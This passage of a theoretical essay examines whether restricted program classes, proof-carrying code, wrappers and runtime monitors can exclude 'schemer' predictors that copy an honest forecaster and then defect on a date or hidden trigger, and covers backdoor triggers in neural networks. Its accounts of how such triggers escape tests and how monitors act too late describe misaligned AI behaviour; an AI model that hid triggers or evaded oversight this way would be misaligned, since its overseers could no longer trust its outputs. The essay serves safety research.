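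The language has no instruction for subtraction, but a program can subtract one from X by counting up from 0 and keeping the previous count. It sets A to 0 and then repeats "X = A, A = A + 1" as many times as the starting value of X. If X starts at 5, the loop sets it to 0, 1, 2, 3 and finally 4. Putting this code inside a second loop, LOOP Y, subtracts Y from X, or gives 0 if Y is larger than X. Loop programs can also add, multiply, raise to powers, and compute the x-th prime number or the x-th decimal digit of the sine of 1/2.

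Meyer and Ritchie proved that Loop programs compute exactly the *primitive recursive functions*. These are the functions one can build from copying and adding one, by substituting functions into each other and using a restricted form of recursion. In this recursion, a function's value at y + 1 may depend only on y, its value at y and any other inputs, which stay fixed.

They also showed how to calculate a limit on a program's running time from its text. Let B₁(x) = 2x, and define each later function by starting from 1 and applying the previous function x times. Then B₂(x) = 2ˣ, and B₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below it. If a program has k instructions and its loops are nested n deep, applying Bₙ k times in a row, starting with the largest input, gives an upper limit on the number of steps it takes.

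These limits let us define a function that no Loop program can compute. Let A(x) = Bₓ(x), so that the level rises with the input. Any Loop program has a fixed nesting depth n and length k. Bₙ₊₁ eventually overtakes k applications of Bₙ, and A(x) is at least Bₙ₊₁(x) once x is larger than n. For large enough x, the program therefore halts before it could count up to A(x). A is related to the function with which Wilhelm Ackermann first showed, in the 1920s, that some total computable functions are not primitive recursive.

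A forecast is never a huge number, so a learner does not need A. Loop also omits the predictor d, which is built from a list of all Loop programs, but d would soon take too long to run. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) points out that any total function is primitive recursive if its running time has a primitive recursive limit. Any program for a function that Loop omits must therefore run longer than every such limit, including the tower of twos, on some inputs. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program that needed the time allowed by the seventh function in the series would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way for any input above two. The restriction to Loop programs excludes no predictor that a physical computer could run on all the inputs it is likely to meet.

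The fact that Matos cites has a constructive proof, which matters for program length too. Meyer and Ritchie use the construction to reduce the nesting of loops, but it works equally well for programs with arbitrary jumps:

1. Give each instruction of the original program a flag. An instruction acts only when its flag is on, after which it switches on the flag of whichever instruction should come next.
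2. Put the whole row of flagged instructions inside one loop, LOOP T.
3. Before the loop, compute a number at least as large as the original program's running time and store it in T.

The register T acts as a clock. If it starts high enough, the Loop program returns the same answer as the original. Otherwise the program still halts, but its answer may be wrong. A short Loop program, with loops nested three deep, can set T to a tower of x twos.

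### Why halting does not exclude schemers

The same construction converts scheming programs. If f is a Loop program, so is the double g that flips f's forecasts from a given date, since comparing two numbers takes only a few instructions. Xu's simulated universes can also be written as Loop programs, because the language can run Conway's Game of Life for any number of steps fixed in advance. If that number were a tower of twos, life would have far more time to evolve than the malign-prior argument needs. Limiting the learner to Loop programs therefore guarantees that every hypothesis outputs a forecast, but it doesn't remove any deceptive civilisations from the class.

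No test can sort Loop programs either, even though they all halt. The schemer that waits for a solution to a polynomial equation is a Loop program whenever f is, because it checks only n candidates on day n, so the earlier proof still applies.

Matos compares Loop programs with programs in general on a range of such questions. The levels in the table are exact, so only the questions marked "decidable" have a computable test.

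| Question about a program | Loop programs | All programs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on every input? | Decidable (always yes) | Π₂ |
| Does it return 0 on input 0? | Decidable | Σ₁ |
| Does it return 0 on some input? | Σ₁ | Σ₁ |
| Does it return 0 on every input? | Π₁ | Π₂ |
| Do two programs compute the same function? | Π₁ | Π₂ |
| Does it return 0 on infinitely many inputs? | Π₂ | Π₂ |

Guaranteed halting makes questions about a single input decidable and some other questions easier. But it doesn't make it any easier to decide whether a program ever departs from the trusted forecast, which is the question that matters most for exclusion. If returning 0 represents a departure, the question is whether the program returns 0 on any input. Matos proves this undecidable with a Loop program that takes a number t, runs another program for t steps with that other program's own text as input,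 and returns 0 if it has halted. The Loop program returns 0 on some input if and only if the other program halts, so a test for returning 0 would solve the halting problem.

Some questions about efficiency are also undecidable. Meyer and Ritchie proved that for programs with loops nested three or more deep, no procedure can always determine whether a program runs substantially faster than its nesting suggests. The nesting gives a safe upper limit on running time, but a program may run well below that limit because it contains a deep loop that never does anything.

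### What a Loop program's text reveals

Some questions about a whole function do become decidable. Since every program halts, one method is to run the program on finitely many inputs and look at the results. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) conjectured that no method does better, so that having the program's text is no more useful than being able to ask for the function's values, but Mathieu Hoyrup found a counterexample.

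For a finite record v of values, let K(v) be the length of the shortest Loop program whose outputs begin with v. A computer can find K(v) by running Loop programs in order of length until one reproduces v. (The analogous quantity for general programs, Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable because some of the programs tried never halt.) The property "for every n, the first n values have K at most n" is decidable from a Loop program's text. If the program is 300 characters long, K never exceeds 300, because the program itself reproduces every record of its values, so only records shorter than 300 values need checking. Someone who sees only the values can never confirm the property, because the next value might always be one that no sufficiently short program produces.

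Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proved that every decidable property comes from these two ingredients. A program can list the Loop programs whose functions have a given property exactly when the property is a computable union of conditions of the form

the function begins with the record v, and for every n, K(first n values) ≤ h(n),

where h is a computable limit that never falls and grows without end. The property is decidable if both it and its negation have this form. Different conditions in the union may use different records and different limits.

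One step in the proof shows why, beyond the function's values, the only useful information in a program's text is an upper limit on its length. Suppose a procedure eventually accepts every Loop program whose function has the property, and no others. Someone who knows only f's values, and that f has a program of at most k characters, can run the procedure on all Loop programs up to that length, discarding each one that turns out to disagree with f. Once the procedure has accepted every remaining program, f must have the property.

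It follows that if a listable semantic class of Loop programs contains f, it also contains a schemer (assuming again that f doesn't settle on exactly one half). Suppose that f is in the class through a condition with a record v and a limit h. Let e be a program that runs for T steps and then halts. Let s be the predictor that, on day n, runs e for n steps and returns f's forecast if e is still running, or the flipped forecast if e has halted. Until day T, s agrees with f, so it meets the condition wherever f does. From day T onwards, s still meets the condition if T is later than the end of v and h(T) is at least the length of s. Some programs run for longer than any given computable function of their own length before they halt, so there is always an e that satisfies both requirements. The class therefore contains s, which is a schemer.

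The result is somewhat weaker than the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which implies that a listable semantic class containing f also contains every flipped copy of f that turns late enough. With Loop programs, a test can keep out schemers that turn early relative to their length. In principle, it could run a program of length L on every history up to a length limit that depends on L and compare the results with f. But that requires a trusted f, and 100 days of rain-or-shine data already allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, histories.

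Choosing a smaller language doesn't remove the problem. Hoyrup's theorem applies to every listable class of total functions, including those computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If f is computable in polynomial time, so is the schemer s, because s runs e for only n steps on day n. However, the theorem covers only semantic classes, which treat all programs for the same function alike. A class that admits some Loop programs for f and rejects others could still exclude every schemer, but guaranteed halting provides no way to choose which programs to admit.

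### Blum's size theorem

Loop omits no function that a learner could realistically use, but a function may need a much longer program in Loop than in a general language. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that there is no computable limit on how much longer. For any decidable class of total programs that can express finite tables, and any computable function b, however fast it grows, there is a function that the class can compute only with programs longer than b(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the function's shortest program in a general language. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* gives the example of a double exponential, b(ℓ) = 2^(2^ℓ).

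Another diagonal argument proves it:

1. Choose a number N, and let q₁, …, qₖ be all the texts in the class with at most b(N) bits. There are finitely many of them, and the test can find them all.
2. Let S be the following predictor. Given a history n days long, with n no larger than k, it runs qₙ and returns 0 if qₙ's forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. On longer histories it returns 1/2.
3. S disagrees with each of q₁, …, qₖ somewhere, so no text in the class with b(N) bits or fewer computes the same function.
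4. The class does contain a longer program for it, because S's forecasts form a finite table followed by 1/2 forever.
5. In a general language, S needs only the test, an interpreter, a program for b and the number N. The first three have a fixed length, and N takes about log₂ N bits to write, so for a large enough N the whole program is shorter than N bits.

Suppose the fixed parts take 10,000 bits and N is 20,000. Writing N adds about 15 bits, so S has roughly 10,015 bits. If b(ℓ) = 2^ℓ, the shortest program in the restricted class has more than 2^20,000 bits, a number with over 6,000 digits.

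*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* explains the gap by saying that a total language builds the proof of termination into the code, whereas a general language leaves it outside. For example, adding a clock to S would turn it into a Loop program no longer than S, the clock and some fixed machinery combined. Since every Loop program for this function is enormous, any clock that runs long enough for S to finish must also be an enormous program. S is short because it can run q₁, …, qₖ without stating in advance how long they will take.

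Around 1970, Robert Constable and Albert Meyer refined Blum's result for restricted languages such as Loop. For any computable margin, some functions need programs in these languages that are longer than their shortest general ones by that margin. Such functions can have simple outputs, as S returns only 0, 1 or 1/2. A richer total language may well have a short program for S, but the theorem also applies to that language, so another function has the same problem there.

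Programs can be arbitrarily longer in Loop than in a general language, but a suitable general language never makes them much longer than they are in Loop. The mathematician Schnorr showed that such a language can translate any listed family of programs while increasing each program's number by at most a constant factor, which adds at most a fixed number of bits to its length.

Requiring programs to be fast can also make them longer, even in an unrestricted language. Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, proved that for some functions, replacing a program with a much more efficient one requires an increase in length that outgrows every computable function. A hypothesis class that accepts only fast programs may therefore need longer programs for some hypotheses, even if a short, slow program for the same function always halts.

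### Fifty extra bits

If the shortest program for a benign function f is 50 bits longer in the restricted language than in a general one, a simplicity prior divides f's weight by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

How much this matters depends on how well the rival predicts. If it rains every day, and f gives rain a probability of 9/10 while the rival gives it 1/2, f gains log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits of evidence on the rival each day and makes up the 50 bits in 59 days. If it instead rains on nine days out of ten, and f gives rain 90% while the rival gives it 89%, f gains only about 0.00076 bits a day on average and takes roughly 180 years to catch up. That delay does little harm, because the two forecasts differ by only one percentage point.

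While a schemer keeps matching f, f cannot make up for added length. Suppose f was 20 bits shorter than the schemer in the general language, which gave it odds of about a million to one. If the restricted language adds 50 bits to f and none to the schemer, the odds become 2³⁰, or about a billion, to one against f, and they stay there until the schemer stops matching f. This 50-bit penalty is larger than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu guesses for the anthropic update. If the class contained no schemers, the same penalty would only slow the learner down. Added length is therefore most dangerous when some schemers remain in the class and the restriction mainly lengthens honest programs.

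For functions that people could actually compute, there is little reason to expect such an imbalance. Add written-out numbers to Loop, so that a program can store any text as a number. One fixed Loop program can then read a stored text and run it until a tower-of-twos clock runs out. Any function whose general program finishes within that time has a Loop program that is longer by at most some constant c, and c is the same for honest and scheming functions. If every hypothesis carries the same c extra bits, every weight shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Some hypotheses may have a shorter native Loop program and so gain up to c bits on the others, but any change of programming language can cause shifts of this kind. (Loop's original five instructions have no written-out numbers. A program must build a number by doubling and adding one, so each stored bit costs several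 instructions, and differences in length between hypotheses grow accordingly.)

The restriction helps the double g even less, because g contains f and needs the same clock. Blum's theorem is a problem for an honest function only if the function's running time outgrows every clock with a short description, and such a function's forecasts would take too long for a learner to use.

For ordinary functions, the restriction more often makes programs harder to write and slower to run. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a general language, a four-line program can do this by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. In the total language T, which the logician Kurt Gödel devised, a recursive call may only go from a number to the one just below it. The function can still be written in T, but the code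 is awkward. Libraries can hide the awkwardness, but they contain a timer that counts down by ones and slows every program that uses it. A better-designed total language can avoid some of this, for example by letting a recursive call halve the number.

The post's other example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. When the post appeared in 2014, people had tried for decades to prove that this always ends, without success. The post argues that any eventual proof is likely to be nasty, and that a language like T would force the complications into the program. This is a serious obstacle for a programmer who wants to know that the program is correct, but less so for a learner. A short Loop program can run the procedure under a tower-of-twos clock. If the procedure always ends within that time, the Loop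 program computes the right function even without a proof, and the learner can give it weight based on its predictions.

Program length increases much more in classes so restricted that programs become tables. The rule "forecast the same weather as seven days ago" takes one line in a general language. In the class of ten-day tables it takes 1,024 entries, one for each ten-day pattern, and so does every other rule. Since all the tables are about equally long, the prior no longer gives the simple rule more weight, and the learner has to work out each entry separately. Seeing every ten-day pattern takes at least 1,024 days, whereas a learner that can express the rule directly might settle on it within a few weeks.

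## Admitting only programs that carry a proof or a safeguard

Loop programs and ten-day tables are easy to recognise because their languages leave so much out. A designer can also keep a general language and require every admitted text to contain something a simple check can find, such as a proof that the program has the desired property or extra code that forces the program to have it. Either requirement produces a decidable class without anyone having to analyse an unfamiliar program.

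### Proof-carrying code

The first approach dates from 1996, when the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee used it for small programs that select network packets inside an operating system. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set it out as a general method for computers that run programs from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "read only from memory addresses that hold valid data", and the sender has to show that the program obeys it:

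1. For each loop, the sender writes down an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches that point. In one of Necula's examples, a program adds up a list of numbers, and the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy on every run.
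3. The sender finds a proof and attaches it to the program.
4. The recipient works out the formula again from the program's text, checks the proof, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so the checker only has to go through the list once. Necula reports that a simple checker fits in a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

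The texts that consist of a program and a valid proof that the program has some property P form a decidable class, even if P itself is undecidable. If the axioms are true, every program in the class has P.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, requiring a proof for each action instead of one for the whole program. In its example, a travel agency's agent books a family's holiday under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The agent must attach a proof to each booking or payment, and a program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof shows that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock never examines the agent's reasoning, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

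A compiler's type checker can do a similar job without a separate proof. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), agents write their actions as code in a version of the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects code that could exceed its access rights. This caused no significant loss in task performance on two benchmarks. But the check only restricts what code can access, so it would not stop a program from making a false forecast, which requires no special access.

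### Honest programs without a proof

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a harmless program that a standard system of axioms for arithmetic can't prove harmless. The program is a predictor, v. On day n, it checks the first n candidate proofs in the system. If none of them proves that 0 = 1, v returns f(x), the honest forecast. Otherwise it returns 1 − f(x).

If the system is consistent, v never finds such a proof, so it computes f forever. But if the system can prove that f never returns exactly one half, then proving within the system that v always agrees with f would amount to proving the system consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the class has to leave out v, even though v is honest.

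Adding the system's consistency as a new axiom would admit v, but the stronger system has its own v. The designer also has to trust each extra axiom. If the axioms contradict each other, they prove everything, and the check will admit every schemer.

Losing v does little harm, because a plainer program for f may well have a proof. Whether incompleteness can rule out every program for a function depends on the property to be proved. If the property is halting on every input, some functions are lost, because every decidable class of total programs omits some computable function. But arithmetic can prove that all Loop programs halt, so the missing functions would take too long to compute anyway. If the property is never producing an output from a checkable list of forbidden ones, no functions are lost, as the wrapping construction below shows.

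### Proof length in the prior

If the proof is part of a hypothesis's text, a simplicity prior penalises the proof's length. A 500-bit program with a 4,000-bit proof starts with 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times less weight than the program would have alone. Because proofs vary in length, this penalty doesn't cancel out across programs, and the prior ends up favouring those that are easy to verify.

No computable function of a program's length bounds the length of its shortest proof of harmlessness. Take any program a, and let p be a predictor that runs a for n steps on day n. If a has returned 1 by then, p gives a forbidden output. Otherwise, it gives f's forecast. If a returns 0, p can be proved harmless by tracing a's run step by step, given a proof that f is harmless. If a returns 1, p is harmful and has no such proof. If there were a computable bound on proof length, an algorithm could separate the programs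 that return 0 from those that return 1 by searching all proofs up to that bound. These two sets are computably inseparable, so no such bound exists.

Replacing the proof with its length shortens the text. The number 4,000 fits into 12 bits, but the check then has to try every text of up to 4,000 bits, about 10¹²⁰⁴ in all. A better option is to base the weight on the program alone and use the proof only for admission. The proof then adds nothing to the hypothesis's length, but the learner can't use a hypothesis until someone has found its proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* similarly notes that an agent that must prove its actions safe has to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

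Cryptography offers another way to save space. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching short certificates to an agent's actions, without restricting how the agent is built. Such certificates usually guarantee only that false ones are too hard to find, not that none exist. That may be enough against an agent with limited computing power, but not for an idealised learner that gives weight to every text that passes the check, including schemers with false certificates.

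### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also want safety to come from how a system is built. They accept that no test works for arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems only from a finite set of models and operations that have proofs of alignment, and forcing every system to halt, for instance with a step counter. A longer version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

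The building method works for properties that survive when parts are combined, such as halting. Each layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a stack of layers does too. Honesty, however, can be lost when parts are combined. The date-triggered schemer g consists of the honest predictor f, a comparison between two dates, a subtraction and a choice between two values, each harmless on its own. The allowed operations would have to be too weak to combine these parts into g but strong enough to build useful predictors. Melo and colleagues don't give such a set of operations, though they acknowledge that altering a halting model's outputs can make it misaligned.

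Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true if a single limit on the number of steps covers all inputs. A program that always stops within T steps can read at most T symbols, so there are only finitely many inputs to try. For inputs of L bits, the check takes 2^L runs. Melo and colleagues call this intractable and suggest that enumerating the regions in which a network behaves linearly may be better. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable scale, but 80 bits is only ten characters of text, and 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion a second.

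The claim is false for programs that halt on every input but whose running time can grow with the input's length. All Loop programs halt, but no test can decide whether one ever gives a forbidden output. Matos shows that no test can even decide whether a Loop program returns the same value on every input. Attaching a proof of halting doesn't help either. Hoyrup's theorem also covers functions that can be proved total from the standard axioms of arithmetic, so any listable semantic class of such functions that contains f still contains schemers.

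*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Exhaustive search can check a single finite system, but no general method can certify a safety property for all finite systems at once. This limit matters if a system can rewrite itself into any of the others, but it doesn't prevent a designer from checking one fixed program.

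The 2025 version also suggests a utility function that includes a growing penalty for running time. The penalty gives a system an incentive to stop, rather than forcing it to stop as a counter does. Melo and colleagues concede that halting does not by itself make a system aligned.

Their most useful proposal here is a filter. A *judge function* takes the input and the model's output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that halts, even if nobody has verified the model.

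### Wrapping every program

The filter yields a decidable class even without guaranteed halting. Let F be a program that always halts and determines, for any history x and output y, whether y is forbidden after x. Suppose that there is always a permitted default output, which a program can compute. For any program p, let W(p) be the following program:

The safeguarded program runs p on the history x. If p returns y, the program applies F to x and y. It returns y if y is permitted and the default otherwise.

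Now admit a text if and only if it has the form W(p) for some program p. This class has four properties:

- It is decidable. The check compares the text with the fixed wording of the wrapper and confirms that the remaining part is a program in the language.
- It excludes every program that gives a forbidden output, because each output has to pass F first.
- It covers every compliant function. If p never gives a forbidden output, then W(p) returns whatever p returns, and runs forever wherever p does.
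- The cost in length is constant. W(p) is longer than p by some number of bits c, which covers F and the code around it. Since c is the same for every p, it cancels in Bayes' rule.

So when harm means giving an output on a checkable list, a class can have weak coverage, exclusion and decidability at once. This doesn't contradict the inseparability theorem, because the class admits only the wrapped version of p. It rejects p itself, even if p is harmless, without determining whether p would have complied. Incompleteness doesn't exclude any functions here either, because one short argument proves W(p) compliant for every p, and a proof-carrying class can therefore admit all the wrapped programs too.

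For example, F could forbid forecasts of rain below 1% or above 99% and replace them with a default of 50%. Then no admitted hypothesis, scheming or not, could give the actual weather a probability below 1%, so a single day's forecast could lose at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of evidence. But an honest hypothesis that correctly gives rain a 99.9% probability would have its forecast replaced with 50%.

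The wrapper has to keep control while p runs, which an interpreter can ensure. It also has to observe everything that matters. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states, in a formal account of AI safeguards, that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can decide only from what it observes.

### Enforceable policies

In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examined which rules can be enforced by monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must be detectable after a finite time and impossible for later behaviour to undo.

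A monitor can enforce the rule "Send no messages after reading a file" with only two states: one for before the first file is read and one for after. It can't enforce "Nobody waits forever for access", because access might still come later, but it can enforce "Nobody waits more than a minute". It also can't enforce rules about information flow, since whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, but it will then stop some acceptable runs, and in the extreme case it will stop every run.

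Wrapping a program changes its text before it runs, and in 2006 Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, worked out what such rewriting can achieve. A rewriter is a program that always halts and turns any program M into a program R(M). To enforce a policy, it must meet two conditions:

1. R(M) always satisfies the policy.
2. If M already satisfies the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.

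For a hypothesis class, the first condition corresponds to exclusion and the second to weak coverage. One example is a ban on writing to the part of a disk from which a computer starts up. No static check can decide which programs obey the ban, but a program can be rewritten to check each step before taking it and halt before a forbidden write.

Rewriters can also enforce some rules that monitors can't. Suppose the existence of a certain file has to stay secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. This is harder to determine than whether the program ever gives a forbidden output, but a rewriter can remove the file's name from every directory listing the program reads. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others never detect it.

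The same method works on a date trigger. A wrapper passes p only the last ten days of weather, without their dates, so p's forecasts cannot depend on the date. The resulting class covers the same functions as the ten-day tables and has the same weaknesses, but a simple rule can now have a short program.

No rewriter can enforce certain policies, as Hamlen and colleagues prove for the policy that a program must halt on at least one input. A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a program may announce that it has finished with a shared resource only if it will never use it again. A monitor can detect a false announcement only when the program next uses the resource, and by then another program may have it too.

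*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose actions can't be undone. A computable gate that must approve each action beforehand, and must never block a compliant run, can enforce exactly those safety properties for which a program can decide whether the actions so far are acceptable. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments. A program can easily check a daily cap on transfers or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. But a ban on emailing personal information to strangers requires a fallible judge to assess whether a text contains any. Such a judge will miss some violations or block some harmless emails, and the information available to it limits how far it can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

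*Tether* (2026) uses formally verified policies to monitor coding agents for violations of checkable rules. On two benchmarks, it caught every violation, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% to 5.0%. These figures cover only runs whose actions *Tether* can model.

### False forecasts

False forecasts are much harder to list than forbidden disk writes. Suppose that on 2 January 2030 the honest predictor f gives rain a probability of 90%, and g therefore gives it 10%. Another honest hypothesis, which predicts a dry spell, might also give 10%, and the learner needs that hypothesis in the class because it might be right. An honest forecaster would even compute the whole function g in a world where the weather reverses in 2030. g's forecast is false only because it disagrees with the actual weather, or with what the program itself has calculated, and the output contains neither.

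If F contained this information, the learner would be unnecessary. To exclude every false forecast, F would have to reject every output after x except f(x). Anyone could then compute f(x) by trying fractions in turn until F permitted one, so F would already be an honest predictor.

Allowing some tolerance doesn't change this. If F permits any forecast within ten percentage points of f(x), then trying 5%, 15%, 25% and so on will find a permitted one. F is then a predictor with an error of at most ten points. A crude but trusted predictor can still be useful in a wrapper because it keeps scheming programs close to its own forecasts, but it also overrules honest hypotheses whenever their forecasts are more accurate than its own.

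A wrapper can also use outcomes. Past weather is part of the history, so F can score a program's earlier forecasts and switch to the default when its recent record is too poor. This rule is checkable, but like the monitor of the shared resource, it acts too late. A schemer that waits for one important decision can succeed with its first false forecast, before it has a bad record.

Requiring a proof has the same difficulty. One can prove that a program's outputs never leave a given range, or that its forecasts don't depend on the date. But proving that its forecasts are honest requires a formal definition of honesty, and the obvious one, agreement with f, again requires having f. Proofs and wrappers therefore remove the need to decide what arbitrary programs do, but only for harms that someone has defined in checkable terms.

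The proposals for AI systems leave this part to someone else. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty of their filter is defining the judge function. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforcement can't fix a contract that specifies the wrong thing. When a condition can't be written as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family, their contracts name an expert, for example a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. The guardrail proposed for Scientist AI likewise relies on the predictor's own estimate of the probability of harm, so it depends on how honest the predictor is.

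## Hardness proofs for programs of limited size

If a designer caps both running time and input length, the undecidability proofs no longer apply, because a test can try every input. The main concern is then how long the test takes.

### Trying every input

Suppose each hypothesis is a program that reads an n-day history, one bit per day, and must return a forecast within T steps. If it runs out of time, its forecast counts as 1/2. Running the program on all 2ⁿ possible histories takes at most 2ⁿ × T steps and gives a complete table of its forecasts, which is enough to decide every semantic question about it.

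A computer that produces a billion forecasts a second would take about one second to fill in the table for 30-day histories, 37 years for 60-day histories, and 40 trillion years for 100-day histories, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Doubling the number of computers adds only one day to the length of history they can cover in the same time.

The limits also weaken S, the program that runs the test on its own text and then does the opposite of the verdict. The exhaustive test takes far more than T steps, so S runs out of time before the test finishes. S still makes any test wrong if the test finishes well within T steps, so a correct test must sometimes take about as long as the programs it examines.

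That requirement is mild. If f and its double g differ on a known history, a single run on that history separates every program for f from every program for g. No test can do this without the limits. Excluding all schemers at once is the hard part, because each can defect on a different history.

### A trigger hidden in a formula

Complexity theorists often model a program of limited size as a *circuit*, a finite network of logic gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into an output. For any logical formula φ with n yes-or-no variables, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)", we can build a circuit h that takes an n-day history x as input. It returns 1 − f(x) if x satisfies φ, and f(x) otherwise.

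This is a finite version of the schemer that waits for a solution to a polynomial equation. The program h has a trigger if some assignment satisfies φ, and is honest on every history otherwise. Deciding whether h has a trigger therefore means deciding whether φ is satisfiable, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does h ever depart from f?" is in NP, because a single history on which they differ proves a "yes". A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a proof. "Does h agree with f on every history?" is in coNP, because the same history proves a "no". The *complete* problems of a class are its hardest, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem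 in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most of the results below depend on that assumption or a similar one.

The classes correspond to the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, with a size limit on everything that "there is" and "for every" refer to.

| Question about a program that always halts | Form | Without size limits | With size limits |
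|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ever depart from f? | There is an input … | Σ₁ | NP |
| Does it always agree with f? | For every input … | Π₁ | coNP |
| Does some trigger always force a given output? | There is a trigger such that for every input … | Σ₂ | Σ₂ᵖ |

### Rice's theorem for circuits

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Borchert and Stephan found a counterpart for *counting properties* of circuits, which depend only on the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. An example is "outputs 1 on an even number of inputs". They proved that every counting property that holds for some counts but not others is hard for UP, the class of NP problems whose "yes" answers each have exactly one proof.

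The core of the argument is short:

1. For any such property, there is a number k such that exactly one of k and k + 1 has it.
2. Take a circuit c that outputs 1 on at most one input. The question is whether it ever does.
3. Enlarge c so that it also outputs 1 on exactly k new inputs. The total is now k or k + 1.
4. A test for the property distinguishes these two totals, so it also answers the question about c.

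This applies to schemers if c outputs 1 wherever h differs from f. Finding such a trigger input is then hard even when there is guaranteed to be at most one.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, strengthened the result to cover problems whose "yes" answers have up to some constant number of proofs. They also showed that the result can't be strengthened much further for all counting properties, unless certain complexity classes contain each other in ways few experts expect. More is known about properties that only finitely many numbers have, such as "h departs from f on zero inputs". Testing for these properties is coNP-hard.

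A full counterpart of Rice's theorem for circuits would be false, because some non-trivial semantic properties are easy to check. For example, "forecasts rain after ten dry days" is a non-trivial semantic property of circuits that read ten days of weather, and running a circuit once on ten dry days shows whether it has the property. Borchert and Stephan's theorem doesn't cover properties like this one because it applies to counting properties, which don't depend on which inputs a circuit accepts. A designer who cares about a short list of specific situations can test them all.

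### Neural networks

A *ReLU network*, a standard type of neural network, consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. The network's inputs can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them, but only finitely many cases need checking, one for each pattern of on and off units. Within each pattern, the network computes a linear function, which standard methods can analyse quickly. A network with 300 units has at most 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

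No known method avoids this kind of explosion in the worst case. Checking that a ReLU network's outputs stay within a permitted range and checking that two networks compute the same function are both coNP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why with a network that encodes a logical formula. The network's output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and reaches 1 for some input if it has one.

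Wurm also proves that checking an arbitrary network for *non-interference*, the property that its output doesn't depend on certain inputs, is coNP-complete. If those inputs hold the date, non-interference rules out date triggers. A wrapper that withholds the date guarantees this without any check. Wurm makes a similar point about networks that must never lower a risk score when a risk factor rises. Checking for this property is also coNP-complete, but an architecture that can only represent such functions makes the check unnecessary.

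These results apply to networks with fixed weights. A designer might prefer one certificate for a range of weights, so that a little more training wouldn't require a new check. Wurm proves that checking a range can be much harder, even for networks in which every unit outputs its weighted sum, which can be checked quickly when the weights are fixed. If the weights in such a network may vary, even within very narrow ranges, determining whether some choice of weights and input produces a forbidden output is as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in many image-processing networks.

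### Triggers that work on every input

The schemer h is triggered by particular complete histories. A planted backdoor is often triggered instead by a small pattern, such as a sticker in the corner of an image, which forces a certain output whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm studies this case, starting with a network, a set of input positions, a finite list of values allowed in those positions, and a target output. The problem is to decide whether the positions can be filled in a way that makes the network produce the target for every choice of the remaining inputs.

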